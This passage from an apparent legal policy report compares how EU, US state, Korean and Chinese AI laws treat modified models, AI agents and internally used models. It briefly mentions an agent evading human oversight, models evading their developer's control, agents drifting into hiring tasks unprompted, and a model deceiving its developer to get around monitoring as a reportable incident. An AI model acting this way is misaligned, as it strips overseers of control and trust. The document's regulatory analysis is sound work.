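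The Commission responds to such criticism by saying that the test is indicative and can change. It calls compute an imperfect proxy, accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today, and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking". It can amend or withdraw the guidelines in response to new technology or experience of enforcement. That experience is only starting to build up, as the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

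The word "indicative" also leaves the Commission room to treat a company that modifies a model using little compute as a provider if the change in risk is significant. The company could fairly object that it had no warning, because the Commission lists exceptions above and below the compute figure when it explains which models are general-purpose, but lists none for modifications. The Commission's answers to common questions also present the one-third figure almost as the rule.

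### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose firm A takes the model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Firm B then adds the same amount to A's version, and firm C adds the same amount to B's. Each firm has added less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, but together they have added nine-tenths of it (2.7 × 10^26 FLOP).

The Commission's guidelines do not address chains like this, and the answer depends on what counts as the "original model" for B and C. If the original model is the version each firm started from, the thresholds rise along the chain, from 1.0 × 10^26 for A to 1.3 × 10^26 for B and 1.6 × 10^26 for C. The guidelines' annex gives this reading some support, because a company that builds on existing weights must count the compute behind them towards its own model's total. On this reading, three firms that each used just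 under a third of their starting model's compute could multiply the total by (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, without any of them becoming a provider.

The alternative is to add up all the changes and compare the total with the first model. B would then become a provider when the total reached 1.8 × 10^26, even though B did only half the work and might not know what A had done. This would close the gap but make B responsible for another company's training data and choices.

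Chains on this scale are unlikely for now because each modification would cost around $100 million. They are much cheaper for small models. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of that compute is 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $110,000 of chip time at the same price. Volunteers and small companies also often build on each other's versions of small open models. These chains matter less, though, because providers below the upper tier have no systemic-risk duties.

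A single modifier can also move a model into the systemic-risk tier. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the modifier isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the original developer never trained a model that large. Unless the Commission relied on its broader standard of significant change, the modified model would meet the definition and nobody would hold the duties.

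### Fine-tuning under California's frontier law

California's SB 53 sets no fractional threshold for modifications. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The text does not specify whether the preceding model has to be the developer's own.

Suppose a small firm takes another company's model, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens. At the prices above, the fine-tuning costs less than $7,000. There are two ways to read the firm's position.

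On the broad reading, the fine-tuned version is a new model whose training compute includes the original run. It is therefore a frontier model. Because the firm trained it, the firm would be a frontier developer, though its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties.

On the narrow reading, the firm is a frontier developer only if it did enough of the training itself. The text supports this reading better, because California's definition covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used 6 × 10^21 operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The narrow reading also fits the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies. The counting rule would still stop a developer from leaving out the compute it uses to improve its own model after the main run.

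New York's definition contains the same condition, but the Illinois one does not. In Illinois, a firm that only lightly fine-tunes a model would have to argue that adjusting a finished model is not training it. That argument is harder to make because the statute counts fine-tuning towards training compute. The Illinois legislature probably didn't intend to cover such firms, but its wording gives them less protection.

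The narrow reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. Under California's law, it would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. The EU would treat the second company as a provider, because it added well over a third of the compute used to train the original model.

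### Three ways to become the provider of a system

The EU's test for systems takes no account of compute. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a company that didn't develop a high-risk system becomes its provider in any of three situations:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
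- **Substantial modification.** It makes a substantial change to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Change of purpose.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Distributors, importers and employers can all take on provider duties in this way, according to a law firm's summary, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. For recruitment and the other listed uses, these rules take effect in December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk duties.

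A company can change a system's purpose without training it. Daniel Schnurr gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A company licenses a general chatbot through an API and writes a template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs. The chatbot returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has changed no weights, so it is far below the one-third threshold for models. But it has turned a general product into a recruitment tool, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system.

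The boundary is less clear when a company gives the same chatbot to all its employees. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the chatbot to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. CERRE points out that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. With a high threshold, an employer could run much of its recruitment through a general assistant without ever having it tested for hiring. Summarising CVs is closer to clerical work than comparing candidates is, and a comparison can easily turn into a ranking. The rule is even harder to apply to agents that start to influence hiring without anyone having decided that they should.

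The Act's exception for systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural tasks may rarely apply to recruitment systems. It excludes systems that profile people, and recruitment systems usually do so in some way, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

When another company takes over as provider, the original provider must give it information and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE notes two weaknesses in this arrangement. The Act doesn't seem to require the company that makes the change to tell the original provider, and a chatbot company with thousands of API customers can't easily find out on its own. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems also have a separate duty to agree in writing what help they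 will give. That duty has no opt-out, so a chatbot company that has forbidden high-risk uses may still have to help a customer who ignores the ban.

### When a recruiting tool has changed substantially

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the company need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

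The main example in CERRE's paper is a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has had it assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, and gives it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never trained or tested it on. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they suit the job. Promotion is a separate use on the Act's high-risk list, and both the data and the video feature may create new risks. Unless all these changes were foreseen in the assessment, the retailer has very probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

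Most real changes are smaller, and the paper also describes four of those.

In one, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the system for every job it advertises, from cashier to accountant. The use is still recruitment, and CERRE considers it unclear whether an expansion within one listed use is enough to make the retailer a provider. Under the Act's wording it probably is, because the vendor had the system assessed for entry-level shop jobs, and ranking accountants is a different purpose. If the vendor had described the purpose as "ranking job applicants", the retailer's wider use would not have changed that purpose. Vendors can therefore reduce their customers' risk of becoming providers by seeking a broader assessment, though they then have to show that the system works for all the jobs it covers.

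In another case, the HR department regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy for different demographic groups shifts slightly. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. Suppose the vendor planned for yearly retraining on condition that the error rate for women stayed within two percentage points of the rate for men. A retrained system is still the product the vendor assessed if the gap is one point, but not if it is five, even though the HR department did the same thing in both cases and may not have measured the gap.

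The retailer might instead use the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. Since the vendor built the settings page, it presumably foresaw that customers would use it, and changes within the range it tested should not count as substantial. This is less certain if the page allows extreme settings that nobody tested, such as giving zero weight to experience.

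In the last change, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly alters the accuracy of the system's predictions. The vendor is already the provider and remains responsible, so the only question is whether the system needs a new assessment. It very likely does unless the first assessment allowed for such a swap within set limits. Vendors now often replace the models underlying their AI products, and a full reassessment each time would be expensive. But an employer that bought a tested ranker would have good reason to complain if the vendor replaced it with an untested one.

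CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. Several of its members would benefit from this. It also suggests that providers periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The one-third rule for models includes no such check, though the chain of firms A, B and C presents much the same problem.

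### The missing guidelines

The European Commission has promised to explain these rules in two sets of guidelines, one on substantial modification and one on responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the series of companies from model developer to final user. Both are on its list of planned publications, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither was out when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published either by early December. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions neither, though it reports a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which is on the same list.

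Companies can get some guidance from another EU product law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices and defines substantial modification in a similar way. In draft guidance on that act, the Commission proposed considering whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. CERRE suggests using the same method for AI. The vendor of the retrained recruiting system, for example, could list bias as a known risk and check whether each update had increased it.

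A vendor designing its first assessment now has to guess how much future change to include. Its customers may become providers by accident if the plan covers too little, but an authority may reject the plan as too vague if it covers too much.

### Colorado, South Korea, China and Brazil

None of these four has a rule like the EU's that is based on a fraction of training compute. Colorado's rule for companies that turn a general product into a decision tool resembles the EU's change-of-purpose rule, but it exempts changes for internal use. The retailer that extends its screening tool to promotions would probably become a provider in the EU, but under Colorado's exemption it would remain a deployer, and no one would have to reassess the tool.

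In South Korea, a using operator that makes a major change to someone else's AI can no longer rely on the developing operator's risk management measures and must take them itself. This rule resembles substantial modification, but an employer that retrains a hiring tool for its own use is ordinarily only a "user", so the rule doesn't apply to it even if the change is major.

Under China's interim measures, a company that offers a model as a public chatbot is a provider, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model. Providers must use lawfully sourced data for both the main training run and later optimisation, so a company that fine-tunes a model has to check the data it uses. The AlienChat convictions were based on rewritten standing instructions. Rewriting them involves no training, so the EU's one-third rule would not cover it.

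Brazil's bill is more lenient towards customers who adapt the AI systems they buy. Its definition of a deployer covers configuring a system and supplying it with data, so a retailer that adjusted the scoring or added attendance records could still be a deployer. In the EU, the same steps might make the retailer a provider.

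## AI agents under definitions that do not name them

The rules on modified systems are written as if a person or company decides to make each change. This fits AI agents badly because they choose many of their own steps. An office agent may book a flight and then sort job applications, a task that perhaps neither its maker nor its user planned.

The EU's AI Act does not contain the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding agent concepts through this year's amendments and decided against it.

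### The Commission's position

The European Commission considers a separate definition of AI agents unnecessary in the Act. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, gives the reasoning. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it more than a model. It is therefore normally an AI system with a general-purpose model inside, and the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply.

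The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require an agent's maker to build in safeguards. The transparency and high-risk rules apply to agents as they do to other systems. The developer of a systemic-risk model must consider what the model could do autonomously when someone builds an agent on it.

The Commission is very likely right that the definitions cover agents. Even an agent built on a narrow model, such as one that controls a warehouse robot, would be an AI system, because it infers how to act and its actions affect its surroundings. But a regulator also has to identify a company with the relevant role, such as provider or deployer, and a purpose in the relevant risk tier, and most of the disagreement is about those.

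The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical work on testing agents' safety and security. Uuk reports that members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed agents as one possible subject for future advice.

### Two objections

Critics argue that an agent has no fixed intended purpose. CERRE adds that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment either, so there is no baseline for judging its later behaviour.

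In EU law, an AI system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells an agent for "any office task" has therefore described a purpose, though a very wide one. But a user gives an agent a goal and the agent chooses the means, which may include a sensitive activity that the user never mentioned. The concept fails only when the agent does something that the provider either didn't describe or expressly excluded.

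The other objection is to the split between provider and deployer, which works best when one company controls how a product behaves and another controls what it is used for. With an agent, several parties share this control. The maker can replace the model overnight, the customer sets permissions, and other companies' tools determine what the agent can reach.

The deployer's role is still fairly easy to assign when the system is an agent. An employer that connects an agent to its email is using the agent under its own authority, even if it didn't choose each step. The provider's role is harder to assign, because a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, and it is hard to tell who changed the purpose when the agent picked the task.

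*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a middle position. It sorts agents into nine deployment categories and matches their concrete actions to the legal duties those actions trigger, so it treats existing law as workable. But it identifies problems specific to agents, including the risk that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will evade human oversight.

### What a general-purpose agent is for

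Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out when an all-purpose product is high-risk. If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's advertising promotes the banned use.

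Whether an agent that can read documents, send emails and manage calendars is high-risk depends on how its maker presents it. If the maker advertises it as "an assistant for every department" and excludes no uses, it is high-risk from the start. If the maker bans hiring uses in its terms but shows a recruiter's shortlist in its advertisement, it is still high-risk. If the maker sells it for travel and scheduling, and excludes every listed high-risk use in all its materials, it is not high-risk.

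In the same draft, the European Commission says that human involvement, such as an approval button, cannot change a system's purpose. It can only help a provider argue for the exception for narrow or preparatory tasks.

Many lawyers have started from the opposite view. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes their reasoning that the user decides what a multi-purpose system is for, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. On that view, a general-purpose agent is not high-risk until a customer repurposes it. The firm thinks the Commission's draft largely confirms this but also creates a presumption against makers who market their products broadly. Many of these makers advertise uses in recruitment and public administration, so the firm warns that paragraph 12 of the draft may be hard to meet.

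The Act's wording counts against the first part of this view. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", so a customer can change the purpose but cannot set it initially. However, Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems that become high-risk when a customer changes their purpose. If nearly every such system were high-risk from the day it went on sale, that rule would rarely apply. The two provisions fit together best if paragraph 12 applies to makers who invite or tolerate high-risk uses, and Article 25 to customers who ignore a maker's clear exclusions.

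Paragraph 12 also gives makers a strong reason to write those exclusions. The Act's list of sensitive uses spans eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. A maker that excluded none of them would have to show that one agent is accurate enough to rank applicants, grade exams and assess asylum claims. Excluding them all takes much less work, and it also frees the maker from most duties to help a customer who repurposes the agent. Paragraph 12 could therefore lead to more careful advertising without much more testing. Still, the paragraph would stop a company from advertising an agent for hiring while disclaiming responsibility for that use.

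The draft is not binding, and consultation on it closed on 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). It does not appear to have done so by early December. The high-risk duties start a year later, but companies designing agents now have to guess which reading will prevail.

### An agent that starts hiring by itself

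CERRE describes a case in which the provider of a general-purpose assistant adds planning and tool use. A company connects the assistant to its information systems, and the agent begins to perform tasks that count as high-risk, although no one deployed it for those tasks.

Suppose a company with 200 employees gives such an agent access to its email, calendars and shared folders, and asks it to save managers time. One manager has received 150 applications for a warehouse job. The agent sorts them, schedules ten interviews and drafts rejections to the other 140 applicants, which the manager sends without much thought. If the company had bought a tool for screening job applications, that tool would be high-risk.

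If the agent's maker advertised it for every department and excluded no uses, then under paragraph 12 the maker is the provider of a high-risk system. This is true even though nobody asked for the hiring task, because the maker's description already covered it.

If the maker consistently excluded use in hiring, the agent was not high-risk when it went on sale. The company would become the provider only if it had changed the agent's purpose, and CERRE considers that rule "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from the agent's own behaviour. A regulator could argue that the company changed the purpose by connecting the agent to an inbox full of job applications, although the company connected every inbox in the same way, for a general reason.

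The regulator's argument becomes much stronger once the manager notices what the agent is doing and lets it continue, because the manager is then choosing to use it for hiring. Before that, quite possibly nobody is the provider of a high-risk system. In that case, the 140 applicants would also have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which depends on the system being high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for foreseeable misuse, but the maker of an agent outside the high-risk tier doesn't have that duty.

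CERRE's case is hypothetical, and CERRE gives no figures on how often agents drift in this way. A company can prevent much of this drift by keeping applicants' files away from a general agent. But the legal problem can arise with ordinary technology, because the provider assesses the intended use before putting the system on the market, and the agent chooses its task afterward.

### New tools

Agents can also gain abilities after their makers sell them. *Grok Bot*, a setup guide from the telephone-service vendor Bland, describes how xAI's agent of the same name can open a Bland account, pay for a phone number from its own wallet and set up the connection. The user only has to pass on a one-time code.

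Suppose the recruiting agent similarly bought a subscription to an online personality test and began adding the scores to its rankings, although the recruiting firm had assessed the agent only for ranking CVs. CERRE lists the addition of external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks. If the firm didn't foresee this change, it could well be a substantial modification.

It is less clear who would have to carry out the new assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change, but Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a company that makes such a modification, and here the agent made it. Software can't hold legal duties, so they would fall on either the firm, which built an agent that can buy tools, or the employer, which gave the agent a budget. The firm is the more natural choice because it is already the provider and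 could have limited the agent to tools the firm had tested. If the firm sold the agent with purchasing switched off and warned against switching it on, the employer would be more clearly responsible.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* treats this as a question of where the boundary lies between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification. A provider can reasonably anticipate that the agent will connect to new calendar programs, because they are much alike, but it can't assess a personality test that it has never seen. An assessment that allowed "any useful tool" would formally cover the change but would do little to show whether the rankings were still fair.

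The substantial-modification test doesn't apply to an agent outside the high-risk tier. A general agent can keep adding tools without a new assessment unless its purpose also changes. New tools also don't count towards the one-third rule for models, since adding them involves no training.

### Agents from different companies

Even approved changes can cause problems when one company's system depends on another's. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's system estimates the risk of surgery and another vendor's system monitors patients afterward, using more sensitive alarms for those the first system rated high-risk.

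Suppose the monitor treats anyone at or above 10% as high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its original assessment allowed, and a patient who would have scored 11% now scores 8%. The monitor then gives this patient less sensitive alarms, although the monitor's vendor has changed nothing. The new estimate may be more accurate, but nobody has tested the monitor with it. Neither vendor has substantially modified its system, yet the two systems together may be less safe than before.

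The hospital knows that it connected the two systems, but agents can also deal with each other without anyone having planned it. An employer's agent might ask a recruitment agency's agent for "the five best people", and the agency's agent might send the five who can start soonest. The employer's agent then invites those five, and applicants with long notice periods lose their chance because two agents from different makers interpreted "best" differently.

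Under the Commission's draft rule, linked agents count as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. The rule works well if one company configured them for that purpose. If the agents found each other on their own, the combination has no obvious provider. The agency and the employer may each have duties for their own agent, but neither has clearly agreed to test the two together.

### The phone-calling agent

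xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, launched Grok Bot in August. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), it describes "AI teammates" that have their own computer, sign into a customer's tools and finish jobs from start to end. Phone calls followed in early November. Hembree (2026), in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, recounts how the agent spent about 25 minutes negotiating an internet bill with the American company Comcast. It turned down three offers of extra services and asked the customer, Peter Yang, to approve the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year.

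By 4 December, users had to approve each call before it started, and could follow a live transcript, join in or hang up. The agent could call only US numbers, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026).

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer the "caller of record". The customer must comply with telephone law, get consent from the people they call, and compensate the company for claims arising from the calls. The customer is solely responsible for everything the agent does, even if they did not intend, anticipate or authorise it. The main exception is loss directly caused by the company's gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

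The customer controls only part of what they are responsible for. They choose whom to call and can end the conversation. But the company supplies the agent, can block numbers or stop calls, and doesn't let the customer switch off the announcement that a virtual assistant is calling.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind the person the agent calls. In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires consent before anyone calls a mobile phone with an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for $500. If the agent called ten people's mobiles without consent, the total would be $5,000. A court would decide from the facts whether the customer or the company made the calls. If the court held the company liable, the company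 could try to recover the $5,000 from the customer under the contract.

The AI Act would divide responsibility differently if the company offered the service in the EU. The company would have to disclose the AI regardless of its terms, and a customer making private calls would have no duties under the Act. But the Act does not settle who pays if the agent accepts a two-year contract that the customer never wanted, so a court would have to look at contract and consumer law.

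Roles become less clear when customers build agents for each other. In *PhoneZero Operator*, a user named Bryan shares a ready-made calling bot on xAI's site, with a notice that it was created "not by SpaceXAI". The bot helps whoever imports it set up accounts with xAI and Telnyx, a telephone company. Bryan leaves legal compliance to "the person using it".

In the EU, Bryan might be the provider of this bot, since even a free product can count. But placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity, and a hobbyist may not be engaged in one. xAI would still be the provider of Grok Bot, but it could argue that the calls come from a separate product made of Bryan's instructions, Telnyx's phone service and a voice set up by the importer. If a regulator accepted that argument and the importer was a private person, there might be no one legally required to ensure that the calls told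 people they were talking to an AI.

### Disclosing for whom an agent acts

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how this duty applies to agents. DLA Piper (2026) reports that an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates contracts or buys things must disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting. The requirement also covers arrangements with several agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

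A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will reach a person or another machine, so it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law regards this as a meaningful expansion, from cases where the interaction is certain to cases where it is plausible. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the agent should also repeat whom it is acting for at key steps such as authorisation and reporting.

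The recruiting agent's emails must therefore identify the employer as well as the AI. This could be awkward for recruitment agencies, which sometimes keep a client's name secret until late in the process. An agency might argue that the agent acts for the agency rather than the client. Grok Bot's announcement is close to the EU standard because it mentions both a virtual assistant and the customer. But Stephenson Harwood notes that a generic reference to an "assistant" is not enough, so the company might need clearer wording in Europe.

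The duty to identify the customer goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only that people are dealing with an AI. A court could decide that the Commission has added a requirement the legislators did not. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By 5 November the Commission had posted them in every official EU language except Romanian, and its page describes them as adopted, so they probably apply now.

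Disclosing that an agent is an AI solves a limited problem. A restaurant that knows an AI is calling for Ms Rossi can refuse to deal with it or ask her to confirm the booking. But a job applicant who learns that an AI is writing for an employer still doesn't learn whether anyone has tested how it ranks applicants.

### American, Korean and Chinese rules

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover the software around a model only indirectly. They apply to models above a training-compute threshold, and connecting a model to a browser or a bank account adds no training compute. A model below the threshold therefore stays outside these laws even if someone builds an extremely capable agent on it.

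Tools do matter once a model is above the threshold. California's SB 53 counts two agent-like behaviors as possible catastrophic risks: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the model's developer or user. A model needs other software to do either, so a developer that tested only the model's answers to questions would miss much of the risk. But SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so an accident caused by a bug in the surrounding code probably would not count, but an attack that the model planned would.

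These frontier laws regulate models, and Colorado and Texas regulate decision tools and AI systems. None of them has a separate category for agents. An older law does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The drafters had automated ordering systems in mind, but the wording is broad enough to suggest that a customer can't get out of an AI agent's online purchase just because nobody checked it.

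Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Companies might otherwise be tempted to use this defence when an agent causes harm. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the law does not create a duty to test agents.

Like paragraph 12, Colorado's exemption for general chatbots depends on marketing and on what the terms of use forbid. In the case of the 150 applications, the employer would probably still be a deployer, because the agent's output materially influenced a hiring decision. But the employer should have notified the applicants beforehand, which it could hardly do if it didn't know the agent was ranking them.

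The Texas ban on intentional discrimination would be hard to apply in this case, because a regulator would struggle to prove intent if the agent rejected older applicants without anyone having wanted it to.

Neither South Korea's AI Basic Act nor China's 2023 interim measures has a separate category for agents. Regulators in both countries also issue guidance and technical standards, which can change faster than the main texts, so a company selling agents there needs to check them too. In South Korea, an employer whose general agent starts ranking job applicants ordinarily remains a "user". China's content duties do not require anyone to test how a public agent ranks job applicants.

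### Gaps by type of agent

In the table, "outside" means the law's definitions do not cover the product or the harm. "No one responsible" means they cover the product but leave unclear who holds at least one important duty. "Lighter rules" means someone has duties, but fewer than the risk would suggest. The entries for the frontier laws concern harm to individuals, such as job applicants. Those laws may still cover the model inside an agent because of catastrophic risks.

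| Type of agent | EU, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | South Korea | China, interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sold for ranking applicants | No clear gap | Lighter rules: no testing | Outside | No one responsible for informing applicants | Outside, unless it is a public service |
| General agent not sold for hiring, which an employer chooses to use for ranking | No clear gap: the employer becomes the provider | No one responsible for the developer's duties | Outside | No one responsible for testing or informing applicants | Lighter rules: mainly on content, if it is a public service |
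| The same agent, if it starts ranking applicants unprompted | No one responsible until the employer notices | No one responsible for the developer's duties | Outside | No one responsible for testing or informing applicants | Lighter rules: mainly on content, if it is a public service |
| Hiring agent that buys an untested tool | Possibly no one responsible for the new assessment | Lighter rules: no testing | Outside | No one responsible for informing applicants | Outside, unless it is a public service |
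| Agents from different companies that together affect a hiring decision | No one responsible for testing the combination | No one responsible for testing the combination | Outside | No one responsible for testing the combination | Outside, unless they are public services |
| Agent that makes private phone calls | Lighter rules: mainly disclosure | Outside | Outside | Lighter rules: mainly telling the user about the AI | Lighter rules: mainly on content |

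## Models and agents used only inside the company that built them

An AI company is usually the first user of its own models. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before its public release, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Some models never leave the company, where they may screen job applicants, review contracts or write code for the next model. A law that applies only once a product reaches the market may cover none of these uses.

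### Own use under the EU AI Act

Article 2(1) of the EU's AI Act treats systems and models differently. It covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, which requires supplying the model to others. Putting into service is broader because, under Article 3(11), it includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

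Suppose the recruiting firm never sold its agent and used it only to hire its own staff in Paris. From December 2027 the firm would still be the provider of a high-risk system, because it would have put the agent into service for its own use. The Act has no equivalent phrase for a company that builds a model and uses it only internally.

The words "in the Union" also matter, because engineers who use an internal system in San Francisco are not using it in the EU. But the Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers of a system if its output "is used in the Union", so it could cover the same system if the company's Dublin office relied on reports the system produced. Pistillo lists this as one of four ways the Act might apply to internal use.

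### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It can be hard to tell which testing is exempt. For example, a hospital trial limited to technical checks unrelated to the system's clinical purpose may still count as development, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*.

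Article 2(6) exempts, potentially for their whole life, systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. A model that the HR department also uses doesn't qualify. A model that only the company's engineers use, to build its next commercial model, is harder to classify. It qualifies only if "scientific" research includes ordinary product development. If so, some of the most capable models in the world could be exempt for as long as their makers keep them private.

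Pistillo proposes reading the provisions together so that the Act covers a company's internal use of a model but not the testing before that use begins. Internal use would also fall outside the Act if the company built and uses the model only for science.

Some testing is not fully internal. CERRE describes developers who put unreleased models on public comparison websites, send a random share of their users to a new version, or give selected customers a private preview. If every such test counted as real-world testing, developers could face heavy compliance costs, but a broad exemption would let them serve many real users without any duties. Article 60 provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems. CERRE finds no such route for general-purpose models, so a preview of one is either exempt or subject to all the duties.

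### The competing readings of recital 97

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act addresses internal use directly, but not very clearly. If a provider builds its own model into a system that it sells or puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The model duties do not apply when the provider uses its model only for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. Yet models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

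On the narrowest reading, the Act does not cover a model that its maker never supplies to anyone, because Article 2 mentions only placing on the market and a recital cannot add to an article. The word "always" would then apply only to models already on the market.

Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive. Staff at a frontier company usually use a model through a system that gives it tools and permissions, rather than working with the bare weights. The company has put that system into service for its own use, so under the recital the model inside it counts as placed on the market. If the model has systemic risk, the exception for internal processes does not apply.

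Some legal scholars hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. This reading would cover a model being tested before release, but not one that the company never intends to release.

Apollo Research's reading best explains the word "always", because a company with a powerful internal model is the most likely to want the exception. But the reading relies heavily on a recital, and judges use recitals to interpret articles rather than to extend them. Even on this reading, the model must have some use in the EU. Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

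### Duties that begin with training

California, New York and Illinois avoid much of this problem because, under their laws, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, not by selling one. Some duties still depend on release. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party", so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally.

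Other duties expressly cover internal use. A large frontier developer's safety framework must address "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed assessments of this risk from the public disclosure requirements, so developers send only confidential summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI points out that the office receives only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company that examines its internal risks less closely has less to report.

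Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", including those that happen inside the company, as MultiState (2025) notes. These duties are recent. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three states use the same definition, which has four categories:

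- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than fifty deaths;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

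### China, South Korea and Brazil

China's interim measures leave internal models out, because they cover only services for the public.

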